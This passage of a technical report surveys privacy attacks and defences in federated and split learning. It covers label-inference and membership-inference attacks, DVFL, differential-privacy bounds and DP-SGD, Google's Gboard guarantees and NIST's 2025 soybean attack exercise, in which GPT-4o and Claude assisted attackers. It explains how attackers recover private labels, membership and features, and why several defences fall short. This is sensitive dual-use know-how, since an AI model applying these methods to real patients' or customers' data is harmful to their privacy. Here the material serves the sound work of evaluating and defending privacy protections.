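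Most of this drop comes from how the researchers adjust the results. Random guessing is right 10% of the time among ten digits and 50% of the time between odd and even, so they divide the accuracy on the odd-or-even task by five to compare the two. Even a perfect attack would then score only 20%. Without the adjustment, model completion was right about 93.3% of the time on the odd-or-even task, and the clustering attack was right 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.5% on the ten-digit task. The attacks recovered the hidden labels about as often as they did with ten digits, but they gained less over chance because guessing is easier with two labels.

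The clustering attack failed on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy fell from 20.5% to 9.6% on the adjusted scale, where guessing scores 10%. If a bank's customers don't form groups that match the medical outcome, the bank may therefore learn nothing from clustering them.

Liu, Xu and colleagues believe that a feature owner's layers mostly learn to describe the features, while the label owner's layers connect those descriptions to labels. They offer a proof that each layer contains at least as much information about the label as the one before. However, the proof assumes that the label is the output of the model's last layer, which is true of a predicted label but not of the true one. Processing the bank's features cannot add information about who really had the side effect, though it can make the information already there easier to use.

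Experiments by Liu, Xu and colleagues support a practical defence, which is to move the cut between the two parties' layers closer to the features so that the label owner runs more of the model. The table gives the share of labels each attack recovered before and after they moved the cut three layers earlier, in tests with one feature owner.

| Images | Clustering, original cut | Clustering, earlier cut | Model completion, original cut | Model completion, earlier cut |
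|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.7% | 85.5% | 96.5% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37.9% | 18.7% | 43.2% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10, a similar collection | 44.3% | 13.8% | 52.8% | 26.5% |
| House numbers | 73.0% | 20.5% | 83.9% | 64.5% |
| Traffic signs | 55.5% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 64.7% |

The joint model's accuracy hardly changed. The defence worked well against clustering on several datasets, but model completion still recovered most of the labels for the digits, house numbers and traffic signs.

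An earlier cut also exposes the bank's features more, because outputs from early layers resemble the original records more closely, as Gu and colleagues found with CalTrain. *HFIA* (2025) describes an attack in which the party with the later layers infers the other party's features with up to 99% accuracy, using extra data equal to less than 1% of the total. A hospital that moves the cut earlier to protect its labels may therefore shift the risk to the bank's customers.

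### Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning

Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning (DVFL), a method by Amalanshu and colleagues, removes feedback to the bank. Its main purpose is to keep training going when a participant's computer or connection fails. A workshop version, *Decoupling Vertical Federated Learning Using Local Self-Supervision* (2024), lists security against gradient attacks as a secondary benefit.

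First, each feature owner trains an encoder on its own data, without labels. One or more aggregators then combine the encoders' outputs and learn to compress them, also without labels. Finally, the label owner collects the compressed outputs and trains a classifier on them using its labels. The label owner sends no gradients to the aggregators, and the aggregators send none to the feature owners.

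In the experiments, the encoders learned by reconstructing their own input. Suppose the bank has two numbers for each customer and must compress them into one. It could add the first number to twice the second and divide by five, then reconstruct the two numbers by multiplying the result by 1 and by 2. A customer with (3, 6) becomes 3, and the reconstruction is exactly (3, 6). A customer with (3, 5) becomes 2.6, and the reconstruction is (2.6, 5.2), a squared error of 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.2. The bank adjusts the encoder to make such errors as small as possible, without needing anything from the hospital.

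Giving up the feedback cost little accuracy in these tests, where "ordinary split training" means that the label owner sends gradients back:

| Data set | Ordinary split training | DVFL |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, each image cut into four strips | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Credit card customers | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Parkinson's disease | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Photographs in seven categories | 99.7% | 99.0% |
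| Handwritten digits, six kinds of measurement | 98.3% | 98.3% |

DVFL was more accurate than ordinary training when the parties had few records in common. With 128 labelled digits in common, its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 65.1% for ordinary training, and with 1,024 it was 88.9%, compared with 87.3%. This is because the feature owners could also train their encoders on thousands of images outside the overlap, which ordinary training can't use. That could be valuable to a hospital with only a few hundred patients.

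Amalanshu and colleagues say DVFL completely eliminates gradient-based inference attacks. This follows from the design, at least for attacks by the feature owners. The bank never receives gradients, so it can't examine their signs or directions, and an attacker using the method in *LEA* has nothing to compare its guesses with. A bank that already knows some patients' labels could still train a classifier on its own features and use it to predict the other patients' labels, as anyone with such data could.

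The claim does not extend to membership inference, which neither the paper nor its appendices discuss. In the last stage, the label owner requests the outputs for each person it has a label for, so the bank can learn who those people are. The design makes their identities easier to hide. The hospital could request outputs for all 40,000 customers and discard those for people who aren't its patients, and the bank would get no gradients that might reveal which ones it kept. But the bank would have to agree to send compressed information about 39,600 people the hospital has never treated. Those outputs could reveal a lot about them, because the encoder learned to preserve enough detail to reconstruct its input.

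DVFL also leaves the finished classifier as exposed to membership inference as any other. The label owner trains it on the labels in the usual way. In the tests with a small overlap, training could run for up to 160 passes over as few as 128 labelled records, though it stopped early if further passes did not help. Small training sets and repeated passes tend to make membership inference easier.

### Split learning with the labels at the hospital

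A hospital that already has both the features and the labels may want a server only for its computing power. Vepakomma and colleagues' version of split learning without label sharing suits this case. The hospital runs the first layers and sends their output to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns its output. The hospital then runs the last layers and calculates the loss, so neither the records nor the labels leave the hospital.

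But the server needs a gradient to train the middle layers, and the hospital has to calculate that gradient from the labels. If the hospital keeps only one final layer, the gradient is again (p − y) × w, and the server can sort the patients into two groups just as the bank could. Keeping more layers at the hospital would make this harder, but the hospital would have to do more of the computing. Whoever runs the server also has less information than the bank, because the server doesn't need the patients' names. They might learn that the 17th record in a batch probably belongs to someone who had the side effect, but not who that person is.

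A server that obtained a candidate record would have trouble testing it during training, because it would need the hospital's private first layers to compute the record's output. If the hospital later released the whole model, the server could run the candidate through those layers and look for a close match among the outputs it had saved from the last pass. The parameters usually change little by then, so a member's output should be nearly the same as the saved one. Like the ProjRes attack on updates, this test would not depend on overfitting. The hospital could prevent it by keeping the first layers private after training.

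### Asking for a prediction by name

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (2022) states that vertical federated learning is "not free from" membership inference attacks. An outsider who never sees the matched list may need less information for an attack here than in other arrangements. A doctor who wants a prediction has to supply only enough information to identify the patient, because the bank and the hospital can each look up the patient in their own files and run their own part of the model. An attacker with access to the same service could therefore test whether a neighbour was in the training data without knowing the neighbour's purchases or test results, since the model's owners would fill in the record. The attacker's lack of the record, on which Gu and colleagues base their argument, would then offer little protection.

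The attacker would still need a way to judge the answer, and without the neighbour's features, they can't easily work out what the model would have predicted if it had not trained on those features. The signal could also be weaker because the bank would supply the neighbour's current purchases instead of those the model trained on. The bank and the hospital could reduce the risk further by logging every request and answering only for patients the doctor is treating.

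## Whether differential privacy protects membership at usable accuracy

Most of the defences described so far control who sees which messages. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one record from what they see, including the finished model. Researchers disagree about whether federated training needs it. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls federated learning "privacy-preserving by design" because raw data never leave the device. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators Through Federated Learning* (2025) says that federated learning alone offers no formal guarantee and that the resulting model can leak information about its training data.

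Differential privacy protects membership by adding random noise, which makes the model less accurate. The drop in accuracy can be negligible with millions of participants, but it can make the model unusable when there are only a few hundred records.

### The limit on any attack

Take two data sets that are identical except that one includes a candidate record and the other does not. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair D and D′, in either order, and for every set S of possible outputs,

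Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ.

Any attack amounts to choosing a set S and calling the candidate a member whenever the output falls in it. If D includes the candidate, the probability on the left is the attack's true-positive rate. The probability on the right is then its false-positive rate, so

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

*Optimal Noise Adding Mechanisms for Approximate Differential Privacy* (2013) derives this limit and a matching one for the attacker's "non-member" verdicts:

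1 − false-positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true-positive rate) + δ.

According to *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013), limits of this kind on false alarms and missed detections are equivalent to the definition of differential privacy. The table uses the stricter of the two limits and assumes δ is small enough to ignore. The last column applies Bayes' rule, by which a "member" verdict can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε.

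| ε | e^ε | Most members found at 1% false positives | At 0.1% false positives | Highest probability of membership, starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.74% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 14.8% | 60% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a neighbour was in the hospitals' training set can't raise that estimate above 2.7%. At ε = 10, the formula gives no useful limit at either false-positive rate.

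These limits hold even for an attacker who has the candidate record, its label and every other record in the training set. They would therefore protect patients even when someone outside the hospital has a copy of the record, a case that Gu and colleagues' argument does not cover.

Developers also need a δ far below one divided by the number of records. A program that picked one of the 400 patients at random and published that patient's whole file would still satisfy differential privacy with ε = 0 and δ = 1/400.

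Papers also differ on what counts as a single change to the training data. In the coin-toss game, another record replaces the candidate, while the definition above leaves the candidate out. Replacing a record can change the output by up to twice as much as removing one, so two systems with the same stated ε may not offer the same protection.

### Clipping and noise

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified form of ordinary gradient training:

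1. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately.
2. Clip each gradient, which means shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer than that.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random bell-curve noise to the total for every parameter.
4. Divide by the number of records and take a step as usual.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the model has two parameters. An unusual patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so clipping scales it down to (0.6, 0.8). A typical patient's gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. Clipping therefore limits the unusual patient's influence on the model, and the added noise hides the influence that remains.

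Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and every step uses all 400 patients. The best-placed attacker knows the other 399 gradients and sees every noisy total. Subtracting the known gradients from a total leaves a reading centred on 1 if the patient took part and on 0 if not. These centres are 1/5 = 0.2 standard deviations apart, so at a false-positive rate of 1% the attacker would find at most 1.7% of members from that reading.

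But each pass over the data gives the attacker another reading. After 100 passes, the distance grows to 0.2 × √100 = 2 standard deviations, and the attacker can find up to 37% of members at the same false-positive rate.

This amount of noise corresponds to an ε of about 10 if δ is 0.00001. The formula's limit for ε = 10 was almost 100%, but calculating the limit directly from the noise gives 37%. The results differ because a single pair of ε and δ only summarizes the noise's effect. A developer who publishes an ε of 10 has promised very little about membership at a 1% false-positive rate, but someone who knows how the developer added the noise may be able to show that the real limit is much lower.

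A stronger guarantee of ε = 1 over the same 100 steps would require noise with a standard deviation of about 37. Divided by 400 patients, that is 0.09 for each parameter. If the model has 10,000 parameters, the noise in each step has a total length of about 9, while clipping limits the useful part to a length of at most 1. With 40,000 patients, the total length of the noise would fall to about 0.09. Private training therefore works best with many records and few parameters, but medical research often has few records and many parameters.

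### One record or one participant

The guarantee covers whatever the two data sets are allowed to differ in. The hospitals could protect each record, each patient or each hospital.

Protecting single records gives the weakest guarantee. If a patient has five notes in the training data and each note has a guarantee of ε = 1, the guarantee for all five together weakens to ε = 5. An attacker's odds that the patient was in the data could rise by a factor of 148 instead of 2.7. The hospitals could avoid this by clipping each patient's combined gradient.

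In federated learning, developers can also protect everything a participant holds by clipping the participant's whole update instead of the gradient for each record. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* calls this client-level privacy. It suits phones, because one phone usually holds one person's data. For two hospitals, it would mean hiding whether Hospital A took part at all. If updates were clipped to a length of 1 and noise of 5 were added to their sum, the average of the two updates would carry noise of 2.5 on every parameter, which would drown out anything the hospitals had learned. Averaged across 6,500 phones, the same noise would be 0.0008 on every parameter.

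The amount of noise needed also depends on who adds it. If the hospitals trust the server, it can add noise once to the total. If they don't, each must add enough to protect its own patients before it sends anything. If 100 hospitals each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 5, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of 50, ten times what the trusted server would need. Secure aggregation can reduce this noise, because each hospital can then add a small share and rely on the others for the rest.

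### Google's keyboard models

Google uses differential privacy to protect all of each participant's data when it trains language models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024) reported more than 30 such models in use, with an ε between 0.994 and 13.69 and a δ of one in ten billion. It describes ε = 10 as a reasonable guarantee and ε = 1 as a strong one.

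The first row of the earlier table supports the second description, but the last row seems to contradict the first description. Google's technical papers help here because they also state the guarantee as zCDP (zero-concentrated differential privacy). For bell-curve noise, the zCDP value is half the square of the distance between "in" and "out" used in the example above. For instance, a zCDP value of 0.29 means a distance of √0.58 ≈ 0.76 standard deviations.

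*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) gives both the zCDP and ε for several launched models, including the first two in the table below. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the zCDP for the other two, and their ε values are converted from it at the same δ. In this table, a member is a phone.

| Model | zCDP | ε | Most members found at 1% false positives, from ε alone | From the noise |
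|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, 2024 | 0.29 | 4.84 | 99% | 6% |
| Spanish in Mexico, 2024 | 1.39 | 11.58 | over 99.99% | 25% |
| English, production model in the 2026 comparison | 0.641 | about 7.5 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| English, new system, 2026 | 0.215 | about 4.1 | about 60% | 5% |

The Mexican model has an ε above 10, yet no attack on it could find more than about a quarter of the phones at that false-positive rate. Google's description of such values as reasonable is therefore easier to defend than it would be from the formula alone, at least when δ is this small and the noise is known.

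The stronger guarantee doesn't seem to have made typing worse for users. Daly and colleagues compared the new English model with the production model in a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group. Typing speed and the rate at which people corrected the keyboard's suggestions were about the same in both groups. The new model took three weeks to train, compared with two months for the production model.

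The improvement came mainly from better scheduling. In the old system, phones trained whenever they were charging and on Wi-Fi, and one phone could take part up to eight times over 5,000 rounds. The new system collects the data before training starts, so it can spread them evenly over the rounds and use each phone's data at most three times. Each phone then has less influence on the model, and hiding that influence takes less noise. For a zCDP of 0.232, the old system would have needed a noise setting of 9.54, compared with 5.16 for the new one.

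To collect the data first, Google had to let it leave the phones. A phone now encrypts its training data and uploads it with a policy that names the one program allowed to read it. That program runs on Google's servers inside secure enclaves, like those in CalTrain. Google publishes the program in a log so that outsiders can check that it adds the promised noise. In the old system, the phones' owners couldn't check what the server did. The new system depends on the enclaves, whose security has known limitations.

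The current Gboard system has a stronger limit on membership inference but a looser rule about where the data may go. For someone who has the finished model, the limit comes from the noise and would be the same if the encrypted data had never been uploaded.

Gboard had 11.8 million uploads for its English model, and each round averaged over 6,500 of them. The two hospitals have 400 patients, so NIST's 2025 soybean exercise is much closer to their situation.

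### How NIST set up the exercise

NIST (2025) studied whether participants could protect genomic data by adding noise themselves, even if the central server was compromised. It used soybean data so that no person's privacy was at stake. The models predicted the plants' traits from their genes.

The data belonged to four simulated clients. NIST's *Genomic Data PETs Testbed & Dioptra Webinar* (2026) explains that the organisers grouped genetically similar plants so that the clients would differ, as real institutions do. Some clients had about 50 plants and others about 200. Each client trained for 100 epochs, or passes over its own data. Mitchell (2025), in *Developing Metrics for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, lists three versions of the models, with ε = ∞ (no noise), ε = 200 and ε = 10.

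Competitors played the server and had to work out the membership of the challenge records. They received those records, external records that were in nobody's training set, and the full membership list of Client 4, which played the colluding client. NIST let each team submit up to three sets of guesses per leaderboard update and ranked the team by its best score.

An attacker of real hospitals would seldom have all of this, though a colluding participant could supply such a list.

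### Bertoli's results

Bertoli's winning attack needed no shadow models. It trained seven ordinary classifiers to recognise members from the probabilities a model returned. An eighth classifier combined their outputs with the model's loss on the record. The attack assigned a record to a client only if the signal from that client's model was strong enough relative to both external records and the other clients' models.

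Assigning the 73 challenge records at random would have been right about 26% of the time. The middle columns of the table compare the attack with seven simpler ones. The last column comes from a separate simulation, in which Bertoli trained a joint model over 50 rounds and tested it on plants it had not seen. That task had four possible answers, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time.

| Noise setting | Bertoli's attack, records assigned correctly | Best of seven other attacks | Average of the seven | Accuracy of the simulated joint model |
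|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 53.42% (39 of 73) | 30.14% | 21% | about 93% |
| ε = 200 | 38.36% (28 of 73) | 28.77% | 20% | 80% to 85% |
| ε = 10 | 24.66% (18 of 73) | 27.40% | 20% | 16% to 47% |

In these results, ε = 10 stopped the attack but left the model too inaccurate to use. At ε = 200, the model lost about ten percentage points of accuracy and the attack still did better than guessing. Bertoli concludes that participants must choose between a model that leaks membership information and one that fails to learn, and that changing the number of local training passes cannot remove that choice.

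The drop from 39 correct records to 18 is too large to be due to chance, but the score at ε = 10 is imprecise. With only 73 records, an attack that is right 35% of the time on average could quite easily have scored 18.

Bertoli also measured true-positive rates on Client 4, where the membership of every record was known. It had 13 members and 103 non-members, so one false alarm gives a false-positive rate of almost 1%. Without noise, the attack found 6 of the 13 members at that rate, and a simplified version of LiRA found 12. With three false alarms allowed, both found all 13, which left that client with almost no membership privacy.

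At ε = 200, the simplified LiRA found none of the 13 at the stricter rate, while Bertoli's attack still found 4. The weak noise had disguised the loss, which is the only signal the simplified LiRA uses, but Bertoli's attack could still identify some members by combining signals. A hospital that tested its noise with only one simple attack could therefore overestimate the protection it provides.

At ε = 10, neither attack found any of the 13 members, but the true detection rate could still be as high as about 20%. These tests were also run on Client 4's model as an ordinary model outside any federation.

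### NIST's own account

Christine Task of Knexus Research, which helped run the exercise, presented the organisers' more pessimistic conclusions in NIST's webinar in June 2026. The most successful attack on the most vulnerable client's model was right 80% of the time. The most successful membership attacks worked about equally well on the models with ε = 10, ε = 200 and no noise, even though those models differed greatly in how well they did their task.

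The organisers had seen the same pattern while preparing the exercise. As they lowered ε, membership attacks kept working long after the noise had made the models useless. In their words, "we lost utility before we gained privacy". They wanted every client's model except the smallest to be right on at least 70% of its training records, which required an ε of at least 5 for the soybean data and at least 20 for a second data set, on dogs.

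Successful attacks did not require great expertise. One team built what the slides call a highly successful attack by giving the problem statement and background material to GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model that was already a year old.

Attackers had less success reconstructing the genes themselves. On the soybeans, resistance to the attacks varied somewhat with the noise setting, but the attackers recovered less than 10% of the genes that identify individual plants. On the dogs, the noise setting made no difference, and later attempts by the research organisation MITRE and by Anthropic's model Claude recovered up to 40%.

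NIST attributes the problem to data with far more columns than patients. A hospital system may have 50 or 100 patients with a given condition and millions of columns of genetic data for each. The organisers had reduced the columns to thousands, but then encoded each genetic letter as four yes-or-no columns, a common practice that multiplied them again. The models were mediocre even without noise, so they had little accuracy to lose. NIST recommends finding a much more compact way to represent the genes before adding noise.

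### Why the accounts differ at an epsilon of 10

Bertoli reports that ε = 10 largely closed the gap that attackers could exploit, but NIST reports that it made little difference. They disagree partly because they measured different things. Bertoli's 53% is an average over all the challenge records, while NIST's 80% is for one client, chosen because it did worst. An attack with 80% accuracy on a quarter of the records and 45% on the rest would score about 54% overall, so both figures could describe the same attack.

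They also looked at different attacks. In Bertoli's table, noise made no difference to the seven other attacks, which averaged about 20% at every setting because they didn't work even without noise. Mitchell reported in 2025 that most teams re-identified 20% to 30% of records in models with differential privacy. Random assignment would achieve 26%, so this result doesn't show that the noise failed. But failed attacks can't account for NIST's finding, which concerns the attacks that did work.

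A more likely explanation is that some attacks recognised a client's kind of soybean instead of individual members. The organisers had given each client genetically similar plants. One team, from MITRE, assumed that soybeans from the same region would have similar genomes and trained its classifiers on that basis. Suppose 80% of the challenge records with northern genes belong to Client 1. An attacker who assigns every northern plant to Client 1 is right 80% of the time on those plants, even if the model is pure noise.

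Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, warn that even a very private model can appear to fail a membership test if the members and non-members differ in some other way. In their example, every training image starts with a black pixel and every test image with a white one. Differential privacy was never meant to prevent this kind of apparent failure. A similar problem arises when tests of language models use old Wikipedia articles as members and new ones as non-members.

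This would also explain how attacks could succeed against models that had stopped working. At ε = 1, no attack can be right more than 73% of the time when members and non-members are equally common and come from the same population. If an attack does better, either the developers made a mistake in adding the noise or the attack uses something other than the record's effect on the model.

Still, an ε of 10 is weak enough that real leakage could also explain NIST's result. With the noise in the earlier 100-step example, an attacker guessing between equally likely members and non-members could be right up to 84% of the time, so a score of 80% wouldn't break the guarantee. NIST's 70% accuracy target applied to training records, whereas Bertoli's 16% to 47% was for new plants under a different training schedule. A model that was right on 70% of its training plants and 35% of new ones would be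 useless to a plant breeder, yet its higher accuracy on members would alone give an attacker an advantage of 0.35. That would fit NIST's description of models losing accuracy before they became private.

To settle the question, an experiment would need to draw each client's members and non-members from the same group of plants, run the same attacks at every noise level, and use enough records to measure a false-positive rate of 1%. Until someone runs that experiment, Bertoli's figures are better evidence that noise weakens an attack that uses information from the model. NIST's figures are a good reason not to promise participants that ε = 10 will protect them.

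### Stated guarantees and measured leakage

The gap between a stated ε and what attackers achieve is often very wide. Researchers can measure it by working backwards from an attack's results, a method that *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) describes as privacy auditing. On CIFAR-10, the LiRA attack found 8.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which multiplies the odds of membership by 84. Since e^4.43 is 84, no attack could do this against a model with an ε below about 4.4.

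Erlingsson and colleagues did a similar exercise with a simple model of shopping habits. With noise that gave ε = 10, the model kept 71% of the training accuracy it had without noise. A loss-based attack found 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%, which implies an ε of at least ln(7.8/5) = 0.44. The true ε therefore lay between 0.44 and 10. With enough noise for ε = 1, the attack found 5.6% of members, hardly better than guessing, but the model kept only 14% of its noiseless training accuracy.

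The stated ε also depends on how it is calculated. For that same model with the same noise, older methods of analysis gave an ε of 8,421 or 37,722 instead of 10. The better analysis proved a stronger guarantee without changing what the model revealed. Hospitals that compare products by their stated ε should check that the vendors calculated it the same way.

A large ε, such as the soybean model's 200, indicates little about how well the training data are protected. At that level, the formula puts practically no limit on what an attacker could learn. Bertoli's attack found 4 of 13 members with one false alarm among 103 non-members, which shows only that ε was at least about 3.5. The samples are too small to tell whether a better attack would have found far more members or the noise was protecting the plants much better than anyone could prove.

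### From soybeans to patients

Besides the small samples and long genomes, two other features of the NIST exercise favoured the attackers. First, the clients trained for 100 passes, which Bertoli calls artificially favourable to membership inference. Real federations usually run far fewer passes between updates. Second, the attackers could query each client's own model. If the hospitals used secure aggregation, the server would receive only the joint result, and each patient would be one of 400 instead of one of 100 or 300.

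Bertoli's accuracy simulation also used favorable conditions, because it divided the plants evenly and at random among the clients. Patients differ from one real hospital to another, and Bertoli expects noise to reduce accuracy even more when clients' data differ in this way.

The two hospitals' model might use only a few dozen numbers for each patient, so it would need far fewer parameters than a model trained on genomes, and the same noise would do less damage. But with only 400 patients, an ε of 1 for each patient would probably prevent the model from learning most of what it otherwise could. With an ε of 10, the hospitals would have to rely on tests showing that the model resists current attacks. They could recruit more hospitals, which would help more than any change to the noise.

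The hospitals can also test the trade-off before they commit any patient data. By October 2026 NIST had published its testbed code and the soybean data, and its *PETs Testbeds* page says the code works with many other data sets in table form. The hospitals could run it on a public set of patient records about as large as their own and see how accurate their model would be at each ε.
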